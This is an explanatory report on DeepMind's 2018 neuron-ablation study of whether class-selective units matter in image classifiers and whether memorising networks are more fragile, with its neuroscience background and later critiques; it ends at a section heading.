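# Early DeepMind Studies of Selective Neurons and Neuroscience-Style Analysis of Neural Networks

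## Selective neurons in brains and in artificial networks

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence laboratory that Google bought in 2014, studied trained neural networks much as physiologists study brains. They recorded the activity of individual parts, switched parts off, and ran behavioural experiments on whole systems. An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Nobody decides beforehand what each part will do, so a network can work well even when its makers have little idea how.

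*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reported the best-known result, that in image-recognition networks, units that responded mainly to one kind of image were no more important to performance than units with no clear preference. This challenged the habit of explaining a system through its most selective cells, which neuroscientists had followed since the 1950s and deep learning researchers had adopted in the 2010s.

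### A small image classifier

One network from that study serves as an example throughout. It sorts photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks. Each photograph is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. These numbers pass through eleven layers, or successive stages of calculation, and then a final output stage produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

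The network is convolutional, meaning that each layer consists of small filters that slide over the image. A filter in the first layer covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, or 27 numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

activation = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₇x₂₇)

A filter applies the same weights at every position in the image. If the weights are positive on the left of the patch and negative on the right, the activation is large wherever a bright area borders a dark area to its right, so the filter detects vertical edges of this kind. The filter's activations across the whole image form a grid called its feature map.

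The first layer has 64 filters, which produce 64 feature maps. Each filter in the second layer takes input from all 64 maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges. The last three layers have 512 filters each. The patch of the photograph that can affect a single activation also grows, from 3 pixels across in the first layer to 15 in the fifth, and by the eighth layer it is wider than the photograph.

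A "unit" is one artificial neuron. In convolutional networks, Morcos and colleagues used the word for a whole feature map, because the same filter produces every activation in the map. This report uses the word the same way. The example network has 2,816 units by this count.

The weights start random. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the network's error on labelled photographs. Training accuracy is the share of these photographs that the network then classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the share it classifies correctly among photographs not used in training. Only test accuracy measures generalisation, because a large network can reach near-perfect training accuracy by memorising the examples, even when the labels have been shuffled at random.

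If we average each feature map in the last layer, a photograph of a cat becomes a list of 512 numbers, which is a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A weighted sum of units, say 0.6 times unit 12 plus 0.8 times unit 40, defines a slanted direction in the same space. Morcos and colleagues use "single direction" for both an axis and a slanted direction. A slanted direction might separate cats from dogs cleanly even where no individual unit does, and someone who inspects units one by one would miss it.

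### Why neuroscience studied one cell at a time

Physiologists studied a neuron by placing a fine electrode next to it and counting its electrical impulses while they presented stimuli to the animal. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the stimulus space that makes it fire, though researchers often use the term more loosely for the stimulus that the neuron responds to most. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes receptive field analysis as the canonical method for studying single neurons.

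David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found the standard example of a selective neuron in 1958, while recording from the visual cortex of a cat. They showed the cat light and dark spots and listened to the cells over a loudspeaker, but heard no response. After several hours on one cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot, and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel put it in a quotation reported in *The life of the cortical column*. The cell was responding to the thin dark line that the edge of the slide cast on the screen, not to the dot, and only when the line was at the right orientation. In Nautilus' *The Accident That Led to Machines That Can See*, Wiesel, at 97, recalled that they found the cause by changing the angle of the slide.

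Hubel and Wiesel (1959) described selective neurons in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, and Hubel and Wiesel (1968) extended the approach to the monkey. Their work earned them a share of the 1981 Nobel Prize. Wurtz (2024), in *David Hunter Hubel*, credits it with opening the current era of research on cortical neurons.

Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, turned the practice into a doctrine. His 1972 paper on single units and sensation proposed five "dogmas", which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. The first is that one has to understand nervous function at the level of cells and their interactions. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word denotes. The fifth is that faster firing in such a neuron means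 greater certainty that its feature is present. *Horace Barlow* (2021) notes that he argued against "pontifical cells", the idea that each percept has its own cell. But if he was right, physiologists could identify the elements of perception by finding these high-level neurons.

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found the most striking candidates for selective neurons while recording from electrodes implanted in the brains of patients with epilepsy. One cell responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all to other faces. Barrett and colleagues place these "concept cells" at the end of the textbook account of vision, in which receptive fields become larger, more complex and less sensitive to changes in appearance at each stage.

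David Marr, a founder of computational neuroscience, had doubts about the doctrine early on. He agreed that nothing else in the brain looks at what the cells are doing, but objected that a complete description of the cells would still leave out what they compute and why. The evidence for the doctrine also came from a skewed sample. Barrett and colleagues attribute the focus on clearly tuned neurons partly to the limits of recording technology, and they point to later studies in which such neurons were relatively uncommon, even in visual cortex.

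### Neurons that respond to mixtures

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, respond to a combination of what the animal sees, which task it is doing and what it is about to do. This is called "mixed selectivity", a term that the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces to Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, who argued in a 2013 paper that the mixing makes these cells useful.

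Suppose that one neuron signals whether a picture is present (a = 0 or 1), another signals whether a tone is present (b = 0 or 1), and a third should fire when exactly one of them is present. A weighted sum of a and b followed by a threshold can't do this, because weights that make the third neuron fire for either alone also make it fire for both together. Adding a neuron whose activity is the product ab solves the problem, since a + b − 2ab equals 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. The product neuron is hard to label on its own because it signals neither the picture nor the tone, but the task is impossible without it or something like it.

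Rigotti and colleagues tested the idea on 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. The task had 24 conditions, each a combination of first object, second object and type of memory test. The researchers added noise to each neuron's responses until its average response no longer differed between the two test types, so that by the usual definition no neuron was selective for test type. A decoder, a simple classifier that reads the whole population, could still distinguish the test types, and it did better as the trial went on and the monkey had more to remember.

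They also estimated how many independent dimensions the activity patterns spanned. The recorded population approached the maximum of 24, while a simulated population of purely selective cells stayed below 8. The recorded population's dimensionality fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, although the decoder could still read out both objects. This drop is only a correlation with behaviour, but it is better evidence than decoding alone, which shows that information is present but not whether the animal uses it.

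Later recordings differ on how common such neurons are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both regions. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes mixed neurons alongside neurons that responded only to number or only to the decision. So the brain seems to contain both kinds, and the presence of mixed neurons does not make the selective ones unimportant.

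Two other studies are directly relevant to the DeepMind work. Ari Morcos and Christopher Harvey (2016) recorded from the parietal cortex of mice that gathered evidence while navigating a virtual maze, and found that quite different patterns of population activity could represent the same accumulated evidence. Joel Zylberberg's *Untuned but not irrelevant* (2017) considered neurons whose average firing does not depend on the stimulus. Such a neuron can still help if it shares random fluctuations with a tuned neighbour. If the neighbour's activity is signal plus noise, and the untuned cell carries the same noise, subtracting the untuned cell's activity from the neighbour's leaves the signal. Researchers who examined only the tuning of individual neurons would overlook this contribution and discard the untuned cell.

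These results all favour distributed representation, in which the pattern of activity across many cells carries information that no single cell carries.

### The habit moves to artificial networks

While some neuroscientists were turning to populations of neurons, deep learning researchers were again finding selective units. One popular technique, activation maximisation, starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. The results resemble the textbook account of vision. Barrett and colleagues show edges in the early layers of one image network, textures in the middle layers and object-like images in the last layers. They also caution that many of the middle-layer images have no meaningful description.

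The most famous selective unit of the period was the "cat neuron". Quoc Le and colleagues, at Google and Stanford, trained a large network on frames from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond most strongly to the faces of cats. The result is appealing because the network was trained without any labels. In 2014 Bolei Zhou and colleagues found something similar in networks trained to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and streets. They collected the image regions that most activated each unit and asked people what those regions had in common. Many units responded to particular objects, although the training labels named only scenes.

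Judging units by eye does not scale well, so in 2017 David Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the procedure with a method called Network Dissection. They took images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, marked the areas where a given unit was most active, and measured how much these areas overlapped with each outlined concept. A unit whose active areas overlapped enough with the outlines of lamps, for example, counted as a lamp detector. The method lets researchers count detectors and compare networks, but a unit that tracks something nobody has outlined will look uninterpretable.

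Researchers soon found an equivalent in language models, the "sentiment neuron", which tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) observe in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that researchers had come to use the selectivity of single units to explain what a network is doing. None of the examples quite supports this kind of explanation. The cat neuron shows that a network can develop a unit that tracks cats, but the rest of the network might make little use of it.

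### What removing a unit can show

Ablation addresses that gap. In the example network, one fixes a unit's activation at zero for every photograph, leaves the rest of the network as it was, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the unit's value no longer varies with the input, it gives later layers no information about the photograph. Ablation therefore tests whether the output depends on the unit, which can't be determined by recording what its activity correlates with. The test is the same for every unit, so it can uncover the importance of a unit whose responses nobody can describe.

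This experiment is very hard to do one neuron at a time in living brains, though Barrett and colleagues thought new methods for controlling cells with light might change that. In an artificial network it takes a line of code, and the researcher can record every unit, remove any one of them, restore it exactly and repeat the test on the same images.

These results still need careful interpretation. Suppose that three units in the example network all carry the same information about cats. Removing one may not reduce accuracy, because the other two remain, and an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the information was unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos raise this problem of redundancy and also point out that ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with it in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a unit. A large drop in accuracy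 is therefore easier to interpret than a small one.

### The DeepMind group and the question in 2017

The four researchers who wrote the 2018 study brought much of this background to it. Morcos had worked with Harvey on the mouse recordings. David Barrett came from theoretical neuroscience and had modelled, with Sophie Denève and Christian Machens, what happens when neurons die. In their 2016 model, the surviving cells of a suitably balanced circuit immediately adjust their firing to preserve the signal, but the circuit fails if too many neurons die. Someone who knew that result would not expect the loss of one unit to be a disaster. Neil Rabinowitz had studied how activity varies together across populations of neurons in the visual cortex. Matthew Botvinick, the senior author, was a cognitive neuroscientist known for work on how the brain detects conflict between competing responses.

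In 2017 it was unclear whether the units that are easy to describe are also the units that matter. Barlow's doctrine suggests that they are, and so does common sense, since a unit that responds only to cats seems useful for classifying cats. The work on mixed selectivity gives a reason to doubt this. Network Dissection offered some indirect evidence for the first view, because networks with more concept-selective units also did better on a separate task of recognising human actions. Morcos and colleagues were not persuaded, because the comparison used the absolute number of such units and the networks differed in size and depth. A larger network would have more selective units even if the proportion stayed the same, and might do better simply because it was larger.

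Engineers had long ablated, or removed, units from deep networks to make them smaller and reduce the computation they needed. In 2014, Pulkit Agrawal and colleagues ranked feature maps by selectivity and asked how few of them sufficed for a given accuracy. But a set of feature maps can be sufficient without being necessary. According to Morcos and colleagues, no earlier study had tested whether a unit's selectivity predicts the damage done by removing it. To test this, they adapted a measure from systems neuroscience to score how much more strongly each unit responds to one class than to others, and ablated every unit, including those that nobody had thought worth describing.

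## DeepMind's 2018 test of whether selective units matter

Morcos and colleagues presented their study at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. If selective units matter more, deleting units with higher selectivity scores should do more damage.

### The three networks

Morcos and colleagues tested three image classifiers of very different sizes. The smallest classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. Each unit in its first layer takes a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, and each unit in its second layer takes a weighted sum of all the first-layer units, with no sliding filters in either layer. An output stage then scores the ten digits. For this experiment, each of the two layers had 128 units, giving 256 units to score and delete.

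The middle network is the 11-layer CIFAR-10 network described above, with its 2,816 units. The largest has 50 layers and sorts photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images, into 1,000 classes. It is a residual network: each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so information can bypass a block in which an experimenter has deleted a unit.

### Scoring selectivity

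The score is modelled on indices that neuroscientists use to describe how strongly a cell prefers, say, one direction of movement over another. Morcos and colleagues averaged each unit's activation over the test images of each class. For a convolutional network, they first averaged over the whole feature map. They then calculated:

selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

Here μ_max is the average for the class that activates the unit most, and μ_other is the average across the other classes. Suppose a unit in the CIFAR-10 network averages 2.0 for cats and 0.5 across the other nine classes. Its index is (2.0 − 0.5) / (2.0 + 0.5) = 0.6. Another unit averages 1.1 for ships and 0.9 across the rest, so its index is 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

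The index depends only on the ratio of the two averages, so a unit that responds only to cats scores 1 whether its average for cats is 0.02 or 20. A unit can also score highly even if it doesn't prefer a single class. If it averages 2.0 for both cats and dogs and zero for the other eight classes, μ_other is only 0.22 and the index is 0.8. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a unit that responded equally to 100 breeds of dog and to nothing else would score 0.82. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that units with a little information about every class, on the other hand, score close to zero.

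Averages also don't show how much the classes overlap. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, calculated the index for units in AlexNet, an influential ImageNet classifier from 2012. In the last layer before the output, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined scored above 0.9. One unit in the layer below scored 0.92 and looked like a detector for monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed monarchs. But its activation was zero for 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs, and at the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else.

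That last figure overstates the problem. Only about one in 580 of the images showed a monarch, so even a good detector would produce many false alarms. Still, a high index does not make a unit a reliable detector of its preferred class.

### Deleting units, and the choice of zero

To measure each unit's importance, Morcos and colleagues set the units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the test loss rose. Loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and for a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If deleting a unit lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that image rises from 0.11 to 0.51, even if the network still classifies the image correctly. Loss is therefore more sensitive than accuracy to small amounts of damage.

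Another way to ablate a unit is to set it to its mean activation instead of zero. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that mean ablation did significantly more damage. They therefore used zero in all their experiments, since a replacement value that is itself disruptive makes it harder to measure what the unit contributed. Engineers who prune networks generally use zero as well.

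In a simple network, the two methods differ only by a constant. A later unit receives the deleted unit's activation multiplied by a weight w, so fixing the activation at c adds w × c to the later unit's input for every image. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) point out in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that this is equivalent to removing the unit and adjusting the constant term of every unit it feeds. One might expect using the mean to disrupt the network less, because it keeps the inputs to later layers at their usual average level.

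Fixing units at their mean activation was no gentler than setting them to zero, probably because many units are silent for most images. If a unit outputs 10 for one photograph in ten and 0 for the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Fixing it at 1 gives later layers a faint false signal on nine photographs out of ten. These signals add up when many units are fixed together. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods only in cumulative ablation, where they deleted more and more units in sequence. They reported no such comparison for single deletions, or for the MNIST and ImageNet networks.

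Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce the difference in general. They used fully connected networks, like the MNIST network above, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. Which method did less damage depended on the activation function, the training method and the order in which they deleted units. Setting units to zero usually did less damage in the second layer, while setting them to the mean sometimes did less in the first.

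Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the replacement value matters. Replacing an activation can do damage through "deletion", because later layers lose information about the input. It can also do damage through "spoofing", because the new value makes the input look like a different one or creates a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects what the unit contributed. They therefore searched for the constant that does the least damage, since any additional damage from another constant must come from spoofing.

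Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences that the model has to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Zero was therefore a worse choice than the mean, the reverse of the 2018 finding, although Li and Janson ablated much larger components than single units.

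Researchers still have not settled on one method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers the mean or a value from another input, because both keep the model closer to its usual activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero in its main experiments but calls it arbitrary, and repeats the experiments with the mean.

Setting ablated units to zero could have biased the result of the selectivity experiment. A perfectly selective unit in the CIFAR-10 network already outputs zero for nine of the ten classes, so fixing it at zero changes nothing for those photographs. A unit that outputs 5 for every photograph has a selectivity index of 0 and carries no information. But fixing it at zero removes 5 times the connecting weight from the input of every unit it feeds, which could do serious damage, whereas mean ablation would do none. Zero ablation may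 therefore exaggerate the importance of unselective units. Morcos and colleagues did not report how selectivity relates to importance under mean ablation, so it is hard to say how large this bias was.

### The results

Morcos and colleagues ranked the units by selectivity and by how much damage deleting each one caused, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

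On MNIST, the correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, close to zero, and many highly selective units made very little difference when deleted. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to be less important. In the ImageNet network, deleting highly selective feature maps also did no more damage than deleting unselective ones.

The CIFAR-10 figure needs careful interpretation because it pools all the layers. In the two convolutional networks, selectivity increased with depth, while deleting units did more damage in early layers than in late ones. These trends would produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage across the whole network even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. For this reason, Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing selectivity across layers.

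Morcos and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation separately for each layer. Most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. The early pattern might arise from the kinds of features those layers detect. A first-layer filter for blue patches would respond more to ships and aeroplanes than to cats, so it would have a fairly high index. A filter for vertical edges would have a low index because it would respond about equally to every class, but the later layers probably need edges to recognise almost anything.

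The later layers matter more for the debate about cat neurons, because researchers usually find units that seem to represent whole objects there. In those layers, a unit's selectivity did not correlate with the effect of deleting it, so selective units were not less important than others.

### Mutual information and weight size

A unit can be useful even if its selectivity index is low, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiment with mutual information. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Suppose a unit in the CIFAR-10 network is on for cats and off for the other nine classes. Its selectivity index is 1, and it provides 0.47 bits. A unit that is on for five classes and off for the other five has an index of only 0.38 but provides a full bit, because it always rules out half the possibilities.

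Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of importance, although the results were a little less consistent than for selectivity. In the CIFAR-10 network, mutual information and importance seemed to be somewhat related in the very early and very late layers. If importance depended on information about class in general, mutual information should have predicted it better than selectivity.

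The other check compared selectivity with the size of each filter's weights. Research on pruning had found that the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights is a good predictor of how much removing the filter harms the network's performance. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that if selectivity also predicted importance, the two measures should be correlated. They found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network.

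This is weaker evidence than the deletions. Two measures can each have a correlation of 0.7 with importance and still be uncorrelated with each other, just as height and training can both predict success at basketball without predicting each other. The pruning research does establish that some units matter more than others and that we can partly predict which ones. In their review, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the size of a feature map's activations may be the deciding factor. The selectivity index can't capture this, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten leaves its index unchanged.

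### Batch normalisation lowers selectivity

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether a common training technique changes how selective units are. Batch normalisation rescales each feature map during training. It subtracts the map's mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a scale γ and an offset β that the network learns:

output = γ × (x − mean) / standard deviation + β

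The DeepMind researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without batch normalisation, and examined four of each kind. Without batch normalisation, a large share of the feature maps were highly selective. With it, selectivity was substantially lower but mutual information was higher. The researchers concluded that batch normalisation makes feature maps less likely to concentrate on one class and more likely to carry information about several. Networks with batch normalisation also withstood cumulative ablation better.

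Centring may explain part of this, though the study did not test it. If batch normalisation centres the values around zero before the network replaces the negative ones with zero, a unit will tend to be active for about half the images instead of a small minority. A unit that is active half the time can provide up to one bit about the class, but it can't be very selective for one class out of ten. Dead feature maps may also explain some of the rise in mutual information. The networks without batch normalisation contained many of these maps, which never respond to anything and so carry no information. If batch normalisation produced fewer of them, the average would rise.

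Amjad and colleagues found a different pattern in fully connected networks trained with batch normalisation and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Mutual information rose, but so did class selectivity by their own measure, especially in networks that replace negative values with zero. Their measure compares the whole distribution of a unit's activations for one class with its distribution over all classes, so the two findings do not strictly conflict. But batch normalisation may not lower selectivity in every kind of network or by every measure.

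### A toy code

A small invented example shows that a less selective unit can carry more information and that the most selective unit can be the least important. Three units encode four equally common classes. The output stage compares the three activations with each class's code and picks the class with the nearest code.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
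| Class B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Class C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Class D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selectivity index | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy after deletion | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Unit 1 averages 1 for its preferred class and 1/3 across the other three, so its index is (1 − 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5. Unit 3 is active only for class A, so its index is 1.

Deleting unit 3 changes the activations for class A from (1, 1, 0.5) to (1, 1, 0). They are now 0.5 away from A's code and 1 away from the codes for B and C, so the output stage still classifies them as A. The other classes are unaffected, so accuracy does not change.

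Deleting unit 1 is much worse. Class A becomes (0, 1, 0.5), which is closer to C's code than to its own, and class B becomes (0, 0, 0), which is D's code. The output stage gets both wrong, and accuracy falls by half.

The example also shows the difference between deletion and spoofing. Without unit 1, nothing distinguishes B from D, so the network must misclassify a quarter of the images whatever constant the experimenter chooses. Fixing unit 1 at 0.4 instead of 0 avoids the mistake on class A, which then stays closest to its own code, and accuracy is 75%. So half the damage from zero ablation comes from deletion, which loses information, and half from spoofing, which makes A look like C.

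This example shows only that such a code is possible. Another code supports the opposite conclusion. If A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0), C is (0, 0, 1) and D is (0, 0, 0), every unit has an index of 1, and deleting any one of them lowers accuracy by a quarter. Only experiments can show which kind of code trained networks use.

### How strong the conclusions were

The best-supported conclusion of Morcos and colleagues is that class selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance. Their experiment measured this directly, with similar results in three quite different networks. The conclusion applies to deleting one unit at a time by setting it to zero, and to damage averaged over all classes. Averaging can hide damage to a single class, since zeroing a unit that is active only for cats can't affect the other nine classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*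 (2018) later reported large drops in accuracy on single classes.

Morcos and colleagues also raised the possibility that highly class-selective units may harm the network, and called for further work. The evidence for this is much weaker. If a unit were harmful, deleting it should reduce the loss, but a negative correlation shows only that deleting selective units tends to do less damage than deleting other units. Batch normalisation improves networks while lowering selectivity, but it also changes many other things, any of which could be responsible for the improvement. To find out whether selectivity does harm, one would have to change it directly during training and see whether the network improved.

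The researchers' most far-reaching suggestion was that methods based on highly selective units, or on finding the best input for a unit, "may be misleading". They gave activation maximisation as an example but did not test it. Activation maximisation shows what drives a unit, and the deletion results don't contradict that information. It could still mislead a researcher who assumes that a unit with a striking image must be important, or who picks out the few clear images and treats them as typical of the network. The study gives good reason to avoid the first mistake, but avoiding the second requires evidence about how many units have clear images.

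Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured class selectivity, a preference for one of the network's output categories, and not feature selectivity, a preference for an image property such as colour, texture or edges. They thought the result might also hold for feature selectivity, because a class can be seen as a very abstract feature, but they had not tested this.

Some evidence suggests that DeepMind's result does not generalize. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 experiment by Ukita, who scored the units of convolutional networks by how selectively they responded to edges at a particular orientation. Deleting highly selective units reduced accuracy more than deleting units with little selectivity. According to Amjad and colleagues, this was true of the shallow layers, while deletions in deeper layers had little effect overall.

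### From "class-selective" to "interpretable"

Morcos and Barrett (2018) explained the study to a general audience in a DeepMind blog post, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*. They asked whether more easily interpretable neurons are more important, and answered that "cat neurons" were "no more important than confusing neurons". A diagram contrasted a neuron that responds only to cats with one that responds to an apparently random set of images, including a burger, a giraffe and a house. Researchers later called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

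The post equates selective neurons with easily interpretable ones, and unselective neurons with confusing ones. But the study measured only selectivity, not how easily people could understand the units. A unit that responds only to cats can reasonably be called interpretable, but a unit without a preferred class isn't necessarily confusing.

The vertical edge detector described earlier is a good test because its weights explain its responses almost completely. But photographs of every class contain vertical edges. If the detector's feature map averages 0.55 for trucks and 0.45 across the other classes, its selectivity index is only 0.1. In the blog post's terms it would be a confusing neuron, and if deleting it greatly reduced the network's performance, that would count as evidence that confusing neurons matter.

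This problem is most serious in the early layers, where Barrett and colleagues describe units with edge-like receptive fields. Those layers also produced most of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10. So unselective units looked most important in the layers where a low index is least likely to mean that a unit is hard to understand.

Some of the blog post's own examples also fall outside what the study tested. Alongside cat neurons, Morcos and Barrett list "sentiment neurons" and "parentheses neurons" as selective neurons that researchers had emphasised. Both come from models that predict text one character at a time, so the models' output categories are characters. The sentiment neuron is selective for a feature of the text rather than for one of those categories, and the study did not test that kind of selectivity. None of its three networks processed language.

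A high index does not guarantee that people can interpret a unit either. Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activated individual AlexNet units and asked volunteers whether each set showed a common object. Only about 4% of the units in the last convolutional layer, roughly 11 of 256, had images in which at least 80% of the volunteers saw an object. That object never matched the unit's preferred class according to the selectivity index. For example, volunteers described one unit's images as dogs, but its preferred class was "monitor". In the next layer, the object matched the preferred class for about 19% of the units with recognisable images.

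The test was strict because Gale and colleagues told the volunteers to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture, so even a perfect edge detector would have failed it.

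## How networks that memorise differ from networks that generalise

The selectivity experiment made up half of the 2018 study. In the other half, which gave the paper its title, Morcos and colleagues investigated why some networks classify new images well while others only remember the images they trained on. They deleted units again, this time to find out how many deletions a whole network could withstand.

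### Networks can fit random labels

The question came from an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). Every training photograph in CIFAR-10 received a label drawn at random from the ten classes, so one photograph of a cat might be labelled "truck" and another "frog". Since nothing in an image predicts its label, a network can get the training labels right only by memorising each image's label.

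Standard networks easily learned random labels. One network with about 1.65 million adjustable numbers reached 100% training accuracy on them, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels for more than a million images in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for random and true labels, and training on random labels took only moderately longer.

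In the experiment, the same network design learned both the real pattern and pure noise. This counts against the common explanation that networks generalise because their design limits what they can learn. Another explanation credited regularisation techniques, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. But when Zhang and colleagues switched off two of them, test accuracy on the true labels fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. The puzzle is still under discussion. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the same observation, that the learning procedure can fit almost anything and yet generalises well.

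The eleven-layer example network has ample capacity to memorise, with about 7.8 million weights in its filters and only 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. If the design doesn't decide whether such a network memorises or generalises, the difference must lie in the weights that training produces. Training accuracy is near 100% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the two kinds of network apart. Morcos and colleagues instead damaged trained networks and compared the effects.

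### Why memorising might make a network fragile

The reasoning starts from description length, the size of the shortest complete description of something. Recording one random choice among ten classes takes about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 random labels take about 166,000 bits, and there is no general way to shorten the list. True labels depend on what the photographs show, so a network can replace much of the list with rules that apply to many images. A memorising network should therefore use more of its capacity, and more directions in the space of its activations, so deleting a direction at random is more likely to remove one it needs.

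Suppose a layer has 100 units, of which a generalising network needs 20 and a memorising network needs 80. If we delete five units at random, the generalising network has a 32% chance of losing none of the units it needs. For the memorising network, the chance is about 1 in 5,000.

Morcos and colleagues offered this only as a rough intuition. It depends on the memorising network using a substantial share of its capacity, but a very large network might store the whole list in a small part of it. The argument also accounts for how often a deletion hits a useful unit, but not for how much damage each hit does. A network that packed its rules into 20 units might suffer badly from losing one, while a network with many backup copies could use 80 units and survive the loss of several.

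### Deleting units and adding noise

To test the idea, Morcos and colleagues trained their three kinds of network on data with some, all or none of the labels shuffled. They then carried out cumulative ablation, deleting units in ten different random orders. They deleted units from both layers of the MNIST network, which had 512 units per layer for this experiment, but deleted feature maps from only the last three layers of the two convolutional networks. Those last three layers hold 1,536 of the example network's 2,816 units.

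They measured training accuracy because a network that has memorised shuffled labels has little or no test accuracy to begin with. Each curve therefore starts near 100% and ends at chance level, once every unit in the chosen layers has been set to zero. In all three kinds of network, accuracy fell sooner in those trained on shuffled labels, though more shuffled labels did not always make a network more fragile.

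Deleting units tests only the axes of the activation space. Morcos and colleagues therefore also added random noise to all the units at once, which pushes the activations in a random direction. They gave more noise to units whose activations varied more, and increased the amount step by step. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on shuffled labels were again consistently more sensitive, so the fragility of memorising networks is not limited to the deletion of whole units.

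Both results fit the argument from description length, but memorising networks could also be fragile for a reason that doesn't depend on how many directions they use. To memorise shuffled labels, a network has to give different answers to photographs that look alike. Many images may therefore lie close to the boundary between two answers, where a small disturbance can change the classification.

### Two hundred networks trained on true labels

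Shuffled labels force a network to memorise. Morcos and colleagues also wanted to know whether fragility distinguishes networks that generalise well from those that generalise poorly when all of them learn from correct labels. They trained 200 networks of the same design on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, but varied the random starting weights, the order of the photographs, and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They varied the learning rate so that some networks would generalise better than others.

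The researchers summarised each network's robustness by the area under its ablation curve. Suppose a network's accuracy is 100%, 95%, 80%, 40% and 10% after we delete 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its feature maps. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.68. An area of 1 would mean that deletion never reduced accuracy. A more fragile network with accuracies of 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 10% has an area of 0.34.

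The five networks that generalised best withstood the deletion of units better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200 networks, those with a larger area under the ablation curve tended to generalise better, but they fell into separate clusters with a jump in robustness between them. Morcos and colleagues thought the training procedure might be converging on a limited set of solutions.

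The learning rate complicates the result because, if some learning rates produce networks that are both fragile and poor at generalising, the two properties will correlate across the whole group even if they are otherwise unrelated. Morcos and colleagues also saw the relationship within clusters, which is some evidence that differences between clusters don't fully explain it.

### Predicting test accuracy without test images

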